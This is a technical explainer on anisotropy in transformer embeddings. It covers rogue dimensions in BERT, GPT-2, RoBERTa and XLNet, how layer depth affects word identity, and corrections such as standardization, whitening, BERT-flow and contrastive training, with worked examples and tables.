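The vectors from BERT's first layer beat GloVe on seven of the nine tests and FastText on six. Ethayarajh writes that the other layers of BERT and ELMo also win on most tests, but BERT's last layer beats GloVe on only three. GPT-2 does badly on almost all the tests. According to Ethayarajh, upper layers and GPT-2 do worse because their vectors are more context-specific.

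GloVe's scores in this table are oddly low, at 0.216 on MEN and 0.339 on WordSim-353. Mu and Viswanath reported rank correlations of 0.80 and 0.74 for the GloVe vectors they used. The scores here are probably lower because the SemEval sentences contain only some of the test words and the comparison limited GloVe to the same vocabulary. The ranking may still be fair, but such low scores are weak evidence of how the vectors would compare over a full vocabulary.

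The success of the BERT vectors is also hard to reconcile with the 5 per cent claim. If a word's embeddings are not centred, their first component lies close to their mean direction, which summarises the word sensibly. Centring makes the first component the direction in which uses of the word differ most, and there is little reason to expect that direction to beat GloVe on tests of what words have in common.

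## 2021: a few dimensions account for most of the cosine similarity

Two years after Ethayarajh's paper, William Timkey and Marten van Schijndel showed in *All Bark and No Bite* that very few dimensions cause a layer's vectors to lean the same way and form a narrow cone. In the upper layers of four models, one to three of the 768 dimensions account for most of the average cosine similarity between random tokens, and often they also determine which pairs of tokens look similar. Timkey and van Schijndel call them *rogue dimensions*. When they removed five dimensions from each layer, most of the cone disappeared, and so did the evidence that GPT-2's last layer keeps almost nothing of a word's identity.

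### One term per dimension

The inner product of two vectors is a sum over dimensions, so their cosine is a sum as well:

$$\cos(u, v) = \sum_{i=1}^{d} \frac{u_i v_i}{\|u\| \, \|v\|} .$$

Timkey and van Schijndel treat each term as the contribution of dimension $i$ and average it over random pairs of tokens. These averages add up to the average cosine of those pairs, and dividing each by that total gives the dimension's share. An even split across 768 dimensions would give each about 0.13 per cent.

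If the two tokens are independent draws, the average contribution is a square:

$$E\left[\frac{u_i v_i}{\|u\| \, \|v\|}\right] = \left(E\left[\frac{x_i}{\|x\|}\right]\right)^2 .$$

A dimension's contribution to the average cosine similarity depends only on its average value after every vector has been scaled to length 1. A dimension whose scaled values average zero contributes nothing, however widely they vary. The dimensions' shares of the average similarity therefore show which of them contain the offset that the vectors have in common.

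Timkey and van Schijndel tested BERT, RoBERTa, GPT-2 and XLNet, which learns by predicting the words of a sentence in varying orders. Each model has 12 layers above a static input layer. They fed the models 85,000 tokens from random Wikipedia articles, in 128-token sequences, and drew 500,000 pairs from the resulting vectors. For comparison, they did the same with 300-dimensional word2vec and GloVe vectors. The table shows the two most anisotropic layers of each model.

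| Vectors | Average random cosine | Largest share | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, layer 11 | 0.640 | 27.5% | 26.9% | 26.5% |
| GPT-2, layer 12 | 0.885 | 76.3% | 13.1% | 7.8% |
| BERT, layer 10 | 0.396 | 81.7% | 0.4% | 0.3% |
| BERT, layer 11 | 0.506 | 88.4% | 0.3% | 0.2% |
| RoBERTa, layer 7 | 0.705 | 72.6% | 19.3% | 3.2% |
| RoBERTa, layer 12 | 0.745 | 66.3% | 26.2% | 2.0% |
| XLNet, layer 10 | 0.887 | 99.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
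| XLNet, layer 11 | 0.981 | 99.6% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| word2vec | 0.130 | 3.1% | 2.3% | 2.3% |
| GloVe | 0.104 | 10.5% | 9.6% | 9.5% |

BERT and XLNet have one rogue dimension each, RoBERTa has two and GPT-2 has three. The static vectors have nothing comparable, although three dimensions of GloVe contribute 30 per cent of its small average cosine similarity. In GPT-2's input layer, the average cosine similarity between randomly chosen vectors is 0.484, but no dimension contributes more than 5.4 per cent of it, so the offset in that layer is spread over many dimensions.

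Timkey and van Schijndel conclude that anisotropy is an artefact of cosine's sensitivity to a few outlying dimensions rather than a global property of the space. This is largely right for the layers above the input, but the dimensions' shares of the average cosine make the non-rogue dimensions look more isotropic than they are. In XLNet's layer 11, the other 767 dimensions contribute only 0.4 per cent of the average cosine of 0.981, or 0.004, but they also account for no more than 2.3 per cent of the vectors' squared length. Removing the rogue dimension would therefore leave much shorter vectors, with an average random cosine of roughly 0.004/0.023, or 0.17. This is slightly higher than for word2vec, so the remaining dimensions still form a wide cone like that of static vectors.

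Rogue dimensions also occur outside text. *Assessing the Impact of Anisotropy in Neural Representations of Speech* (2025) reports an average random cosine of 0.46 for the speech model wav2vec2, and dimensions whose means are far above the median. But transformers, the type of network used by all these models except ELMo and the static ones, do not always develop a cone. Machina and Mercer (2024) found in *Anisotropy is Not Inherent to Transformers* that the large Pythia models have isotropic embedding spaces.

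### A worked example from XLNet

In the last layer of XLNet, dimension 667 has a mean of 180. The values in the other 767 dimensions have a mean of −0.084 and a standard deviation of 0.77. These figures are enough to estimate the average random cosine by hand. Suppose that dimension 667 equals exactly 180 for every token. It then adds 180², or 32,400, to each vector's squared length, and the others together add about

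$$767 \times (0.77^2 + 0.084^2) \approx 460 .$$

The inner product of two random vectors is also close to 32,400, so their cosine should be about 32,400/32,860, or 0.986.

The measured average is lower, at 0.884, probably because dimension 667 is not near 180 for every token. Timkey and van Schijndel describe the variance of this layer's rogue dimensions as exceptionally high. When they plotted the values of the most variable dimension in each layer, many of the plots had two separate peaks, one of them belonging to a particular token or position. A token with a value near zero in dimension 667 would be almost at right angles to all the tokens with a value near 180. If 5 per cent of tokens were like this, both members of a random pair would have the large value about 90 per cent of the time, and the average cosine would be about 0.89.

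The shares support this explanation. Dimension 667 contributes 97.3 per cent of the 0.884, which leaves 0.024 for the other dimensions. If that dimension's value were constant, the others could contribute at most their share of the squared length, 460/32,860, or 0.014.

### Raising the average and driving the variation

Cosine similarity can still be useful when its average is high, because a constant offset leaves the order of the cosines mostly unchanged. Conversely, a dimension with a mean of zero and a very large variance adds nothing to the average but can determine which pairs have high or low cosines.

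The two effects are connected. For a dimension with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the product $u_i v_i$ of two random tokens has mean $\mu^2$ and variance

$$2\mu^2\sigma^2 + \sigma^4 .$$

With a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, the variance of the product is 1. With a mean of 10 and the same standard deviation, it is 201. A dimension far from the origin thus magnifies its own variation, and quite modest differences between tokens can swamp everything else. (The formula leaves out the division by the vectors' lengths, which dampens the effect when one dimension makes up nearly the whole length.)

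To measure the effect on variation, Timkey and van Schijndel removed the dimensions with the largest contributions and recomputed the cosines of the same pairs. They then squared the correlation between the old and new cosines to get $r^2$, the proportion of the variance in the original cosines that the remaining dimensions can account for. They report $r^2$ for one, three and five removed dimensions. But for the four transformers, the columns for three and five are identical in every layer, presumably through a copying error, so the table below omits the column for five.

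| Vectors | $r^2$, one dimension removed | $r^2$, three removed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, input layer | 0.999 | 0.996 |
| GPT-2, layer 11 | 0.967 | 0.352 |
| GPT-2, layer 12 | 0.819 | 0.232 |
| BERT, input layer | 0.999 | 0.997 |
| BERT, layer 11 | 0.046 | 0.048 |
| BERT, layer 12 | 0.213 | 0.214 |
| RoBERTa, input layer | 0.810 | 0.770 |
| RoBERTa, layer 11 | 0.591 | 0.319 |
| RoBERTa, layer 12 | 0.566 | 0.301 |
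| XLNet, input layer | 0.999 | 0.996 |
| XLNet, layer 11 | 0.124 | 0.150 |
| XLNet, layer 12 | 0.028 | 0.024 |
| word2vec | 0.998 | 0.993 |
| GloVe | 0.987 | 0.954 |

In layer 11 of BERT, 767 of the 768 dimensions together account for less than 5 per cent of the variance in cosine similarity. In the last layer of XLNet, they account for less than 3 per cent. Ranking pairs of tokens by cosine similarity in these layers is in effect ranking them by one coordinate. Lower layers are also affected. In layer 2, removing one dimension lowers $r^2$ to 0.580 in BERT and 0.584 in RoBERTa.

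The GPT-2 results show why the average and the variation need separate tests. One dimension supplies 76 per cent of the average random cosine in GPT-2's last layer, not much less than the 88 per cent in BERT's layer 11. But removing that dimension leaves an $r^2$ of 0.819, against 0.046 for BERT. Most of the variation in GPT-2's last layer disappears only when the next dimensions are also removed.

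Timkey and van Schijndel ran the same test with Euclidean distance, removing the dimensions with the highest variance. A common offset does not affect distance, so comparing the two measures shows how much of the effect on cosine comes from the mean. The comparison is possible only for BERT and GPT-2, because the printed distance results for RoBERTa and XLNet are identical to the cosine results. In layer 6 of BERT, removing the most variable dimension left distances almost unchanged, with an $r^2$ of 0.988, while removing one dimension from the cosine lowered $r^2$ to 0.343. No dimension in that layer varies enough to dominate distances, so much of the rogue dimension's effect on cosine must come from its mean, as the formula above suggests. Distance can also be more sensitive than cosine, as in layer 9 of GPT-2, where removing three dimensions lowered $r^2$ to 0.002 for distance and 0.490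 for cosine.

### Full stops, first positions and the model's predictions

The dominance of rogue dimensions is harder to accept because they seem to encode little about meaning. Timkey and van Schijndel looked at the most variable dimension of each layer across 10,000 Wikipedia tokens and found that its value often depends on whether the token is a full stop or comes first in the input. In layers 2 to 11 of GPT-2 and RoBERTa, two tokens in first position had an average cosine above 0.99, compared with 0.623 in GPT-2 and 0.564 in RoBERTa for tokens in other positions. The vectors of first tokens in GPT-2 therefore tend to point in almost the same direction, even though a first token has no earlier words to draw on and its vector would be expected to depend mainly on the word itself.

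The same dimension tends to behave this way across successive layers. Timkey and van Schijndel attribute this to residual connections, which add each layer's input to its output and so carry a large value into later layers.

They also tested whether the models' predictions depend on these dimensions. For each dimension in the last four layers, they set its value to zero for every token by setting the LayerNorm parameters $g_i$ and $b_i$ to zero. They then compared the model's word predictions before and after using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are the same and grows as they differ more. They averaged the divergence over 10,000 predictions to measure how much the model's predictions depend on that dimension.

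Removing the dimensions that dominate cosine similarity from the final layers of GPT-2 and XLNet had almost no effect on the models' predictions. Each model's last step computes a score for every word in the vocabulary as a weighted sum of the vector's coordinates, then converts the scores into probabilities. If a dimension has nearly the same weight for every word, changing its value shifts all the scores by nearly the same amount, so the probabilities barely change. The XLNet result is especially convincing because removing the dimension meant setting it to zero, far from its usual value of about 180.

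The mismatch was milder in BERT, and Timkey and van Schijndel add that removing a rogue dimension often changes the predictions more than removing an ordinary one. Setting a dimension to zero also removes its constant part, which later steps may rely on, so a large effect would not prove that differences between tokens in that dimension matter. The experiment therefore shows that a dimension's influence on cosine similarity is a poor guide to its influence on predictions, but it does not show that every outlier dimension has little effect on predictions. *BERT Busters*, also from 2021, describes outlier dimensions whose removal disrupts the model.

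### The 2019 measures without five dimensions

Timkey and van Schijndel repeated Ethayarajh's measurements on their four models, first with all dimensions and then without the five that contribute most to cosine similarity in each layer. With all dimensions, they found the same cone, including in RoBERTa and XLNet, which Ethayarajh had not tested. XLNet's last two layers were even more anisotropic than GPT-2's.

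They report that without the five dimensions, the average random cosine does not exceed 0.25 in any layer of any model. This cannot be true of GPT-2's input layer, where the average is 0.484 and the five largest dimensions contribute at most 26 per cent of it, which leaves about 0.36. The claim is consistent with the shares they give for the layers above the input. Removing the dimensions also made the averages much more similar across models and layers, so most of the differences that Ethayarajh found between models came from a few dimensions.

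Self-similarity changed even more. With all dimensions included, two uses of the same word in the upper layers of GPT-2 and XLNet were no more similar than two random tokens. Once the five dimensions were removed, uses of the same word were clearly more similar than random tokens in every layer of every model. Part of the change is arithmetical, because a lower random average raises the maximum possible value of Ethayarajh's adjusted score. In GPT-2's last layer, that maximum rises from 0.115 to at least 0.75.

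Ethayarajh found a different pattern of similarity between words within a sentence in each model. When Timkey and van Schijndel removed the five dimensions, this similarity rose fairly steadily with depth in all four of their models. The words of a sentence therefore seem to become more alike as they take in the same context, which one would expect, though some of the rise may come from any remaining offset.

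*Positional Artefacts Propagate Through Masked Language Model Embeddings* provides an independent check on BERT and RoBERTa. Dimension 557 holds the lowest value in 96.6 per cent of BERT's token vectors, and dimension 588 holds the highest value in all of RoBERTa's. The paper links these outliers to the vectors that encode each token's position. Setting the outliers to zero brought the average cosine similarity of 1,000 random token pairs from film reviews close to zero in both models and raised self-similarity. This test removed only the few dimensions with unusually large magnitudes, so the result does not depend on deleting a fixed number of the largest contributors to cosine similarity.

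### What remains of the claim about depth

Ethayarajh's description of GPT-2's last-layer vectors as almost maximally context-specific no longer holds. Timkey and van Schijndel conclude that every layer preserves information about a word's identity, and after a simple correction, similarities in the last layers also agree well with human judgements of word similarity. Ethayarajh's more general claim, that context shapes a word's vector more in higher layers, still holds for BERT and RoBERTa. *Positional Artefacts* found that self-similarity still fell towards the top layers after the outliers were removed, though from a higher level. A word's vectors in different contexts therefore become less similar with depth, but much less so than the 2019 figures suggested.

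Rogue dimensions also weaken other evidence for the drift. Yamagiwa and Shimodaira found that a variance ratio falls with depth, but this ratio corrects only for the common offset, not for the variance of rogue dimensions. If a rogue dimension separates a word's use at the start of a text from its other uses, the difference counts as an effect of context.

A probe is a small classifier trained on a model's vectors to test whether some property can be read from them, and it does not use cosine. In *Model Internal Sleuthing*, Li and Subramani (2025) applied probes to every layer of 25 models, from BERT to Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters. One task was to name a word's base form, such as *walk* for *walked*. In English, the accuracy of linear probes started between 0.8 and 1.0 and declined with depth in every model family. The decline was steepest in BERT and its relatives, which process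 text in both directions, and smallest in one-directional models with more than 5 billion parameters. In two models of about 7 billion parameters, accuracy also tended to fall as training went on.

Li and Subramani also trained probes to predict a random label assigned to each word form. These probes did almost as well as the real ones at every depth, which means the real probes were mostly recognising word forms, not a deeper grouping of *walk* with *walked*. This hardly matters for whether a vector still identifies its word, since recognising the form is enough. A more serious worry is that the decline may partly reflect a hard task, because there are very many base forms to choose from and rare ones account for most of the errors. Still, the results agree with the corrected picture, in which word identity weakens with depth but does not vanish, and they suggest that large one-directional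 models keep more of it.

*Large Language Models Are Human-Like Internally* (2025) uses the predictions read from each layer to calculate how surprising each word of a text is. With depth, these values agreed less with those of a bigram model, which uses only the preceding word (a correlation of −0.92), and more with those of OPT-66B, a model with 66 billion parameters (0.95). Later layers clearly make better use of context when predicting the next word. But some such trend is almost inevitable, because training pushes the top of the network towards good predictions, and it does not measure how much of the current word's identity is left.

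Words with unrelated meanings, such as *bank*, allow a more direct test, because a layer that uses context should separate the meanings. Ma, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Layer-wise Representations of English and Chinese Homonymy in Pre-trained Language Models*, did this for 100 English words, with ten sentences for each of two meanings, in models of up to 8 billion parameters. Their score is the average angle between uses with different meanings minus the average angle between uses with the same meaning, after adjustment for anisotropy. They found no depth that was best for all models:

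| Model | Layer with the best separation | Depth | Score in degrees |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 7 of 12 | 58% | 18.5 |
| DeBERTa-v3-large | 12 of 24 | 50% | 25.3 |
| GPT-2 | 9 of 12 | 75% | 9.6 |
| GPT-2 XL | 48 of 48 | 100% | 15.8 |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 6 of 32 | 19% | 16.9 |
| Qwen 2.5, 7B | 8 of 28 | 29% | 14.0 |

The adjustment does little to correct these scores. Ma and colleagues subtract a random-word baseline from each of the two similarities before comparing them, but the two baselines should be nearly equal, so they mostly cancel. All angles are small in a narrow cone, so the score shrinks even if the meanings are just as distinct. This makes the late peak in GPT-2 more believable, because its cone narrows in the upper layers, which should have lowered the score. The early peaks in Llama and Qwen are less certain, because Feng and colleagues found that random cosines in a smaller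 Llama model rise again in the last layers, which could produce some of the decline after the peak.

Scott, Pat and Liesaputra (2026), in *Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs*, extended the test to Qwen 2.5 with 32 billion parameters. For pairs of sentences that use a word in two senses, they measured the cosine distance (1 minus the cosine) between the word's two vectors. In Qwen, the median distance rose from 0.38 in the early layers to 0.63 in the middle layers, fell to 0.42 in the late layers, and rose again in the last layer. GPT-2 small and Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters followed a similar pattern. Meanwhile, the model's predictions for the next word after each sense kept moving further apart. Scott and colleagues say this qualifies Ethayarajh's claim that vectors become more context-specific with depth.

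However, they used raw cosines, so a narrowing cone could produce the late decline by itself. They argue against this by saying that anisotropy in one-directional models peaks in the middle layers, where word senses are furthest apart. But in Timkey and van Schijndel's measurements, GPT-2 becomes more anisotropic towards the top layer. The average distance between two random tokens falls from 0.54 in layer 8 to 0.36 in layer 11 and 0.12 in layer 12.

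A control experiment by Scott and colleagues supports the same conclusion for Llama. They measured the distance between two uses of a word in the same sense, such as *cat* in "The cat chased the mouse" and in the reversed sentence. This distance also shrank, from 0.223 in the middle layers to 0.190 in the late ones, while the distance between different senses fell from 0.546 to 0.482. The distance between senses was about 2.4 times the control distance in the middle layers and 2.5 times in the late ones, so the senses did not move closer together relative to the control.

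Scott and colleagues also replaced a word's vector in one sentence with the same word's vector from the other. In the late layers of all three models, about 95 per cent of the ten most likely next words then matched those for the sentence the vector came from. The late-layer vectors still encode the difference between the word's senses, even where raw cosine similarity makes the vectors look more alike.

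## Corrections: centering, standardization, whitening and ranks

Late-layer vectors encode information about words that raw cosine similarity hides, so it makes sense to transform the vectors before comparing them. The transformations differ in how much anisotropy they remove and how much data they need. They clearly help with models trained only to predict words. Current embedding models, trained specifically for comparing texts, need much less correction, and whitening can make them worse.

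### Three linear corrections and an example

Centering subtracts the mean vector $\mu$ of a collection from every vector in it:

$$x' = x - \mu .$$

This removes the shared offset, but a dimension with a very large variance still dominates. Standardization also divides each dimension by its standard deviation $\sigma_i$:

$$z_i = \frac{x_i - \mu_i}{\sigma_i} .$$

Every dimension now has a variance of 1, but any two dimensions that varied together still do. Whitening removes these correlations as well. It starts from the eigendecomposition of the covariance matrix, $\Sigma = U \Lambda U^\top$, where the columns of $U$ are the principal components and the diagonal matrix $\Lambda$ holds their variances $\lambda_j$. With vectors written as rows,

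$$\tilde{x} = (x - \mu)\, U \Lambda^{-1/2} .$$

Whitening centres the vector, rotates it so that its coordinates run along the principal components, and divides each new coordinate by its standard deviation, $\sqrt{\lambda_j}$. The covariance matrix becomes the identity, which is isotropy in the strict sense. Keeping only the first $k$ columns of $U \Lambda^{-1/2}$ also reduces the vectors to $k$ dimensions by discarding the weakest components, whereas all-but-the-top discards the strongest.

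As an example, take two dimensions with a correlation of 0.8. The first has a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 10, and the second has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The covariance matrix is

$$\Sigma = \begin{pmatrix} 100 & 8 \\ 8 & 1 \end{pmatrix} .$$

The table follows three vectors from this collection, $a$, $b$ and $c$, through the corrections.

| | $a$ | $b$ | $c$ | cos(a, b) | cos(a, c) | cos(b, c) |
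|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw | (110, 1) | (110, −1) | (110, 0) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Centred | (10, 1) | (10, −1) | (10, 0) | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Standardized | (1, 1) | (1, −1) | (1, 0) | 0.00 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Whitened | (1.00, 0.33) | (0.99, −3.00) | (0.99, −1.34) | 0.00 | 0.32 | 0.95 |

Centering barely helps here, because all three vectors lie on the same side of the mean in the high-variance dimension. Standardization puts the two dimensions on the same scale, and $c$ ends up exactly halfway between $a$ and $b$. But the collection as a whole still has nine times as much variance along the diagonal where both coordinates rise together (1.8) as perpendicular to it (0.2).

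Whitening moves $c$ close to $b$. With a correlation of 0.8, a vector one standard deviation above the mean in the first dimension should be about 0.8 standard deviations above the mean in the second. Vector $a$ slightly exceeds this, while $b$ and $c$ fall short, and whitening gives that shortfall as much weight as the first dimension. This can help if the two dimensions largely repeat the same information, because whitening counts that information only once, while standardization counts it twice. But if the shortfall is mostly noise, whitening magnifies it.

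### Comparing ranks

Rank correlation needs no statistics from a collection. One replaces each coordinate by its rank among the coordinates of the same vector, from 1 for the lowest to $d$ for the highest, and correlates the two lists of ranks. If there are no ties, and $r_i$ and $s_i$ are the ranks of coordinate $i$ in the two vectors, the result is Spearman's correlation:

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6 \sum_i (r_i - s_i)^2}{d(d^2 - 1)} .$$

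When each vector's values are replaced by their ranks, a rogue dimension still takes the highest or lowest rank, but its size no longer matters. A dimension that ranks first in both vectors adds $3(d-1)/(d(d+1))$ to the Spearman correlation, which is 0.004 for 768 dimensions. By comparison, the rogue dimension in the last layer of XLNet added about 0.86 to the average cosine.

Converting values to ranks does not remove an offset that is spread over many dimensions. If a hundred dimensions usually have somewhat higher values than the others, they usually rank higher too, so two unrelated vectors will still be correlated. Ranking also gives small differences among the many coordinates near zero as much weight as far larger differences elsewhere.

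### Agreement with human judgements about words

*All Bark and No Bite* compares most of these corrections on word similarity. Timkey and van Schijndel took 4,577 word pairs from four sets of human judgements: RG65, WordSim-353, SimLex-999 and SimVerb-3500. These sets rate words without any context, so the researchers averaged each word's vectors over 200 to 500 Wikipedia sentences. They then computed the rank correlation between the model's similarities and the human ratings for every layer of BERT, RoBERTa, GPT-2 and XLNet, and averaged it over the four sets. (This gives the 65 pairs of RG65 as much influence as the thousands in SimVerb.)

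Standardization worked best overall, improving on raw cosine everywhere except in the early layers of BERT. Ranks helped in every layer of every model, though often by less than standardization or all-but-the-top. Centering alone helped substantially in most models but failed in the last layers of GPT-2 and XLNet. The rogue dimensions there vary so much that they still dominated cosine similarity after centering, as in the centered row of the example.

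All-but-the-top with seven components removed was generally effective, but the last layers of RoBERTa and GPT-2 still agreed poorly with human judgments. Removing only one component worked better for RoBERTa. In GPT-2's last layer, no number of removed components helped much. This is surprising because seven should be more than enough to cover its three rogue dimensions. One possible reason is that deleting a few components doesn't even out the hundreds of ordinary dimensions, as standardization does.

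Earlier studies found that similarities computed from the last layers of these models matched human judgements poorly, and some researchers concluded that those layers were specialized for the training task. After correction, the late layers matched human judgements as well as the middle layers did, or better, so most of the apparent decline came from how the vectors were compared. The experiment did not test whitening, so it doesn't show whether removing the correlations between dimensions would have helped further.

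### BERT-flow and whitening on sentences

Whitening and a more elaborate method, BERT-flow, became popular through work on sentences. Averaging BERT's token vectors is a simple way to get a sentence embedding, but in 2019 and 2020 such averages did worse than averages of GloVe vectors on tests of semantic textual similarity (STS). The scores are again rank correlations with human ratings, multiplied by 100, this time for pairs of sentences.

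Li, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *On the Sentence Embeddings from Pre-trained Language Models*, blamed the shape of the embedding space and proposed BERT-flow. It is a small network that learns an invertible function $f$ from a standard Gaussian distribution, which is isotropic, to the distribution of BERT's sentence embeddings. Applying the inverse to an embedding $u$ gives the corrected vector. Training maximizes the average over many sentences of

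$$\log p\big(f^{-1}(u)\big) + \log \left| \det \frac{\partial f^{-1}(u)}{\partial u} \right| ,$$

where $p$ is the Gaussian density. The first term is largest at the origin, so on its own it would shrink all the vectors to a point. The second term measures how much $f^{-1}$ expands volume and penalizes shrinking. BERT itself does not change, and the training uses no similarity ratings.

To keep the function invertible, each coupling layer leaves one part of the vector, $x_1$, unchanged and adds a learned function of it to the rest:

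$$y_1 = x_1, \qquad y_2 = x_2 + g(x_1) .$$

Subtracting $g(x_1)$ undoes the step, however complicated $g$ is. Random permutations between the layers change which coordinates each layer leaves fixed. Unlike whitening, such a network can straighten a curved cloud of embeddings.

Li and colleagues compared BERT-flow with simpler corrections on the STS Benchmark (STS-B), using the last layer of BERT-base. Uncorrected vectors scored 47.29. Standardizing them raised the score to 55.46, removing the ten strongest directions raised it to 60.40, and combining standardization with removing six directions raised it to 63.51. BERT-flow scored 65.62. The combined correction achieved nearly nine tenths of BERT-flow's gain, although they chose the number of directions to remove using rated validation data. They argue that BERT-flow does better because it discards no information, but standardization also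 preserves all the information.

A few months later, *Whitening Sentence Representations for Better Semantics and Faster Retrieval* (Su, Cao and colleagues, 2021) showed that whitening does about as well as the network. The table gives results for BERT-base with the first and last layers averaged. "Test sets" means that the correction was fitted to all the sentences in the test set, without their ratings. NLI is a large collection of sentence pairs made for natural language inference, the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another. The averages are calculated from the published scores.

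| Correction | Fitted to | STS-B | SICK-R | Average of seven sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 59.04 | 63.75 | 63.7 |
| BERT-flow | NLI | 58.56 | 65.44 | 65.4 |
| BERT-flow | Test sets | 70.72 | 63.11 | 69.6 |
| Whitening | NLI | 68.19 | 63.6 | 67.6 |
| Whitening | Test sets | 71.34 | 60.6 | 69.2 |
| Whitening, 256 dimensions | Test sets | 71.43 | 62.2 | 69.9 |

The effect of a correction depends heavily on the corpus it is fitted to. BERT-flow gains 5.9 points on average when fitted to the test sentences but only 1.7 when fitted to NLI. Whitening loses less when fitted to another corpus, but scores on SICK-R, a set of sentence pairs rated for relatedness, fall after whitening fitted to its own sentences.

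Whitening assumes that all directions of variation matter equally for meaning, and only tests can show whether this holds. Su and colleagues justify it on other grounds, arguing that the coordinate formula for cosine requires a standard orthogonal basis and that anisotropic vectors suggest the basis is not one. This confuses the coordinate system with the data, since vectors can be anisotropic in a standard orthogonal basis, and their cosines are then still the cosines of the real angles between them.

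Huang, Tang and colleagues (2021), in *WhiteningBERT*, found much the same a week after Su and colleagues. Whitening raised the average score over seven datasets from 62.97 to 67.76 for BERT and from 59.53 to 67.72 for RoBERTa. Scores on SICK fell by 1.2 to 5.5 points for all four models they tested, although they call the improvement consistent. For LaBSE, which was already trained to place translations of the same sentence close together, the average rose only from 71.56 to 71.71.

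The choice of layers affects scores as much as the correction does. In Huang and colleagues' experiments, adding BERT's first layer to its last raised the score by 7.0 points before whitening, and whitening then raised it by another 4.8. Li and colleagues say their default averages the last two layers, but Su and colleagues checked the code and found that it averages the first and last.

These gains are real, and *TSDAE* (2021) reports an independent implementation that reproduced BERT-flow's results. It is less clear that they reveal hidden knowledge of meaning. Some evidence suggests they do. The rank correlation between BERT's similarities and edit distance, which counts the changes needed to turn one sentence into the other, was −50 before BERT-flow and −28 after it, close to the −25 for human ratings. BERT-flow thus made similarity depend less on wording. However, *Extracting Sentence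 Embeddings from Pretrained Transformer Models* (Stankevičius and Lukoševičius, 2025) applied a range of such techniques to sentence vectors built from random token vectors, which contain no knowledge of meaning. On STS, these almost matched vectors derived from BERT. A method can evidently score well on these tests just by weighting shared words sensibly, so a higher score does not prove that a correction has uncovered knowledge of meaning.

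### Contrastive training

BERT-flow and whitening held the best results only briefly. In April 2021 Gao, Yao and Chen (2021), in *SimCSE*, changed the model's own weights so that its vectors spread out during training. Their loss for sentence $i$ in a batch of $N$ is

$$\ell_i = -\log \frac{e^{\cos(h_i, h_i^+)/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} e^{\cos(h_i, h_j^+)/\tau}} .$$

Here $h_i$ is the sentence's vector, $h_i^+$ is the vector of a matching text, the other $h_j^+$ belong to unrelated sentences, and $\tau$ is a constant that sets how sharply the loss reacts to differences. The loss falls when matching vectors move together and unrelated ones move apart. In the unsupervised version, the match is the same sentence processed a second time, and the two vectors differ only because dropout randomly switches off a tenth of the values inside the network. The supervised version uses pairs in which one sentence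 follows logically from the other, with contradictory sentences as extra negatives.

The part of the loss that pushes sentences apart acts directly on the shared offset. For $m$ vectors of length 1 with mean $\bar h$, Jensen's inequality gives

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_i \log\Big(\frac{1}{m}\sum_j e^{h_i \cdot h_j/\tau}\Big) \;\geq\; \frac{1}{\tau m^2}\sum_i\sum_j h_i \cdot h_j = \frac{\|\bar h\|^2}{\tau} .$$

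Making the left side small therefore forces the mean towards zero. Gao and colleagues also argue that training flattens the spectrum. The eigenvalues of the matrix of inner products add up to a constant, and when all the inner products are positive, the sum of the inner products is an upper bound on the largest eigenvalue. The bound can fail when some inner products are negative. If half the vectors were at one point and half at the opposite point, the mean would be zero but all the variance would lie along one line. The loss discourages this arrangement, because the exponential gives the closest pairs the most weight, but the eigenvalue argument alone doesn't rule it out.

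Gao and colleagues also re-tested the earlier methods under the same conditions as their own method, SimCSE. Their averages are not comparable with those above because papers had combined the scores in different ways. Averaged BERT vectors scored 56.70. Whitening and BERT-flow, both fitted to NLI, scored 66.28 and 66.55. Unsupervised SimCSE scored 76.25 and the supervised version 81.57.

A more even spread of vectors explains only part of this advantage. Gao and colleagues measured *alignment*, the average squared distance between matching sentences, and *uniformity*, a score for how evenly the vectors cover the sphere. BERT-flow and whitening improved uniformity but moved matching sentences further apart. SimCSE improved uniformity and kept matching sentences close. When Gao and colleagues used the same dropout pattern for both copies of a sentence, the two vectors were identical, so the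 model had nothing to learn about keeping matches together. Uniformity still improved greatly, but the score on the STS-B development set fell from 82.5 to 43.6.

*DiffCSE* (2022), a later method, did well without more uniformity. It reports vectors about as uniform as those of averaged BERT but with much better alignment, 0.097 against 0.177 for SimCSE (lower is better), and attributes its improvement to the better alignment. *CSE-SFP* (2025) describes uniformity and alignment as inherently in competition, which makes sense because pushing all vectors apart also tends to separate texts that belong together.

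Whitening helps less once a model has been trained on pairs of texts. Gao and colleagues found that it added 9.6 points to plain BERT but only 2.1 to Sentence-BERT, a version fine-tuned on labelled sentence pairs. Forooghi, Sadeghi and Lu (2024) found in *Whitening Not Recommended for Classification Tasks in LLMs* that it improved STS scores for BERT and LLaMA, lowered them for OpenAI's embeddings, and generally did not work for fine-tuned models. Some researchers instead apply whitening during training so that the model can adapt to it, as in *Whitening-based Contrastive Learning of Sentence Embeddings* (2023).

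### What whitening can damage

Whitening divides each principal component by its standard deviation. If one component has ten thousand times the variance of another, whitening enlarges the weaker one a hundredfold relative to the stronger. This helps when the weaker component carries meaning, but often that component is mostly noise. Truncation limits the amplified noise by dropping the weakest components. Su and colleagues found that keeping about a third of the dimensions was close to optimal for most STS sets.

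The correction also needs a lot of data. In 768 dimensions, centering estimates 768 numbers and standardization twice as many, while whitening estimates 295,296 separate entries of the covariance matrix. In LLaMA's 4,096 dimensions it estimates 8.4 million. Suppose the true variances were all equal to 1. By a standard result about random matrices, the variances estimated from $N$ vectors in $d$ dimensions would still range from about

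$$\big(1 - \sqrt{d/N}\big)^2 \quad \text{to} \quad \big(1 + \sqrt{d/N}\big)^2 .$$

If the true covariance were the identity, the eigenvalues estimated from 10,664 sentences would still range from 0.54 to 1.6 for BERT and from 0.14 to 2.6 for LLaMA. Whitening would then stretch some directions and compress others because of sampling error alone.

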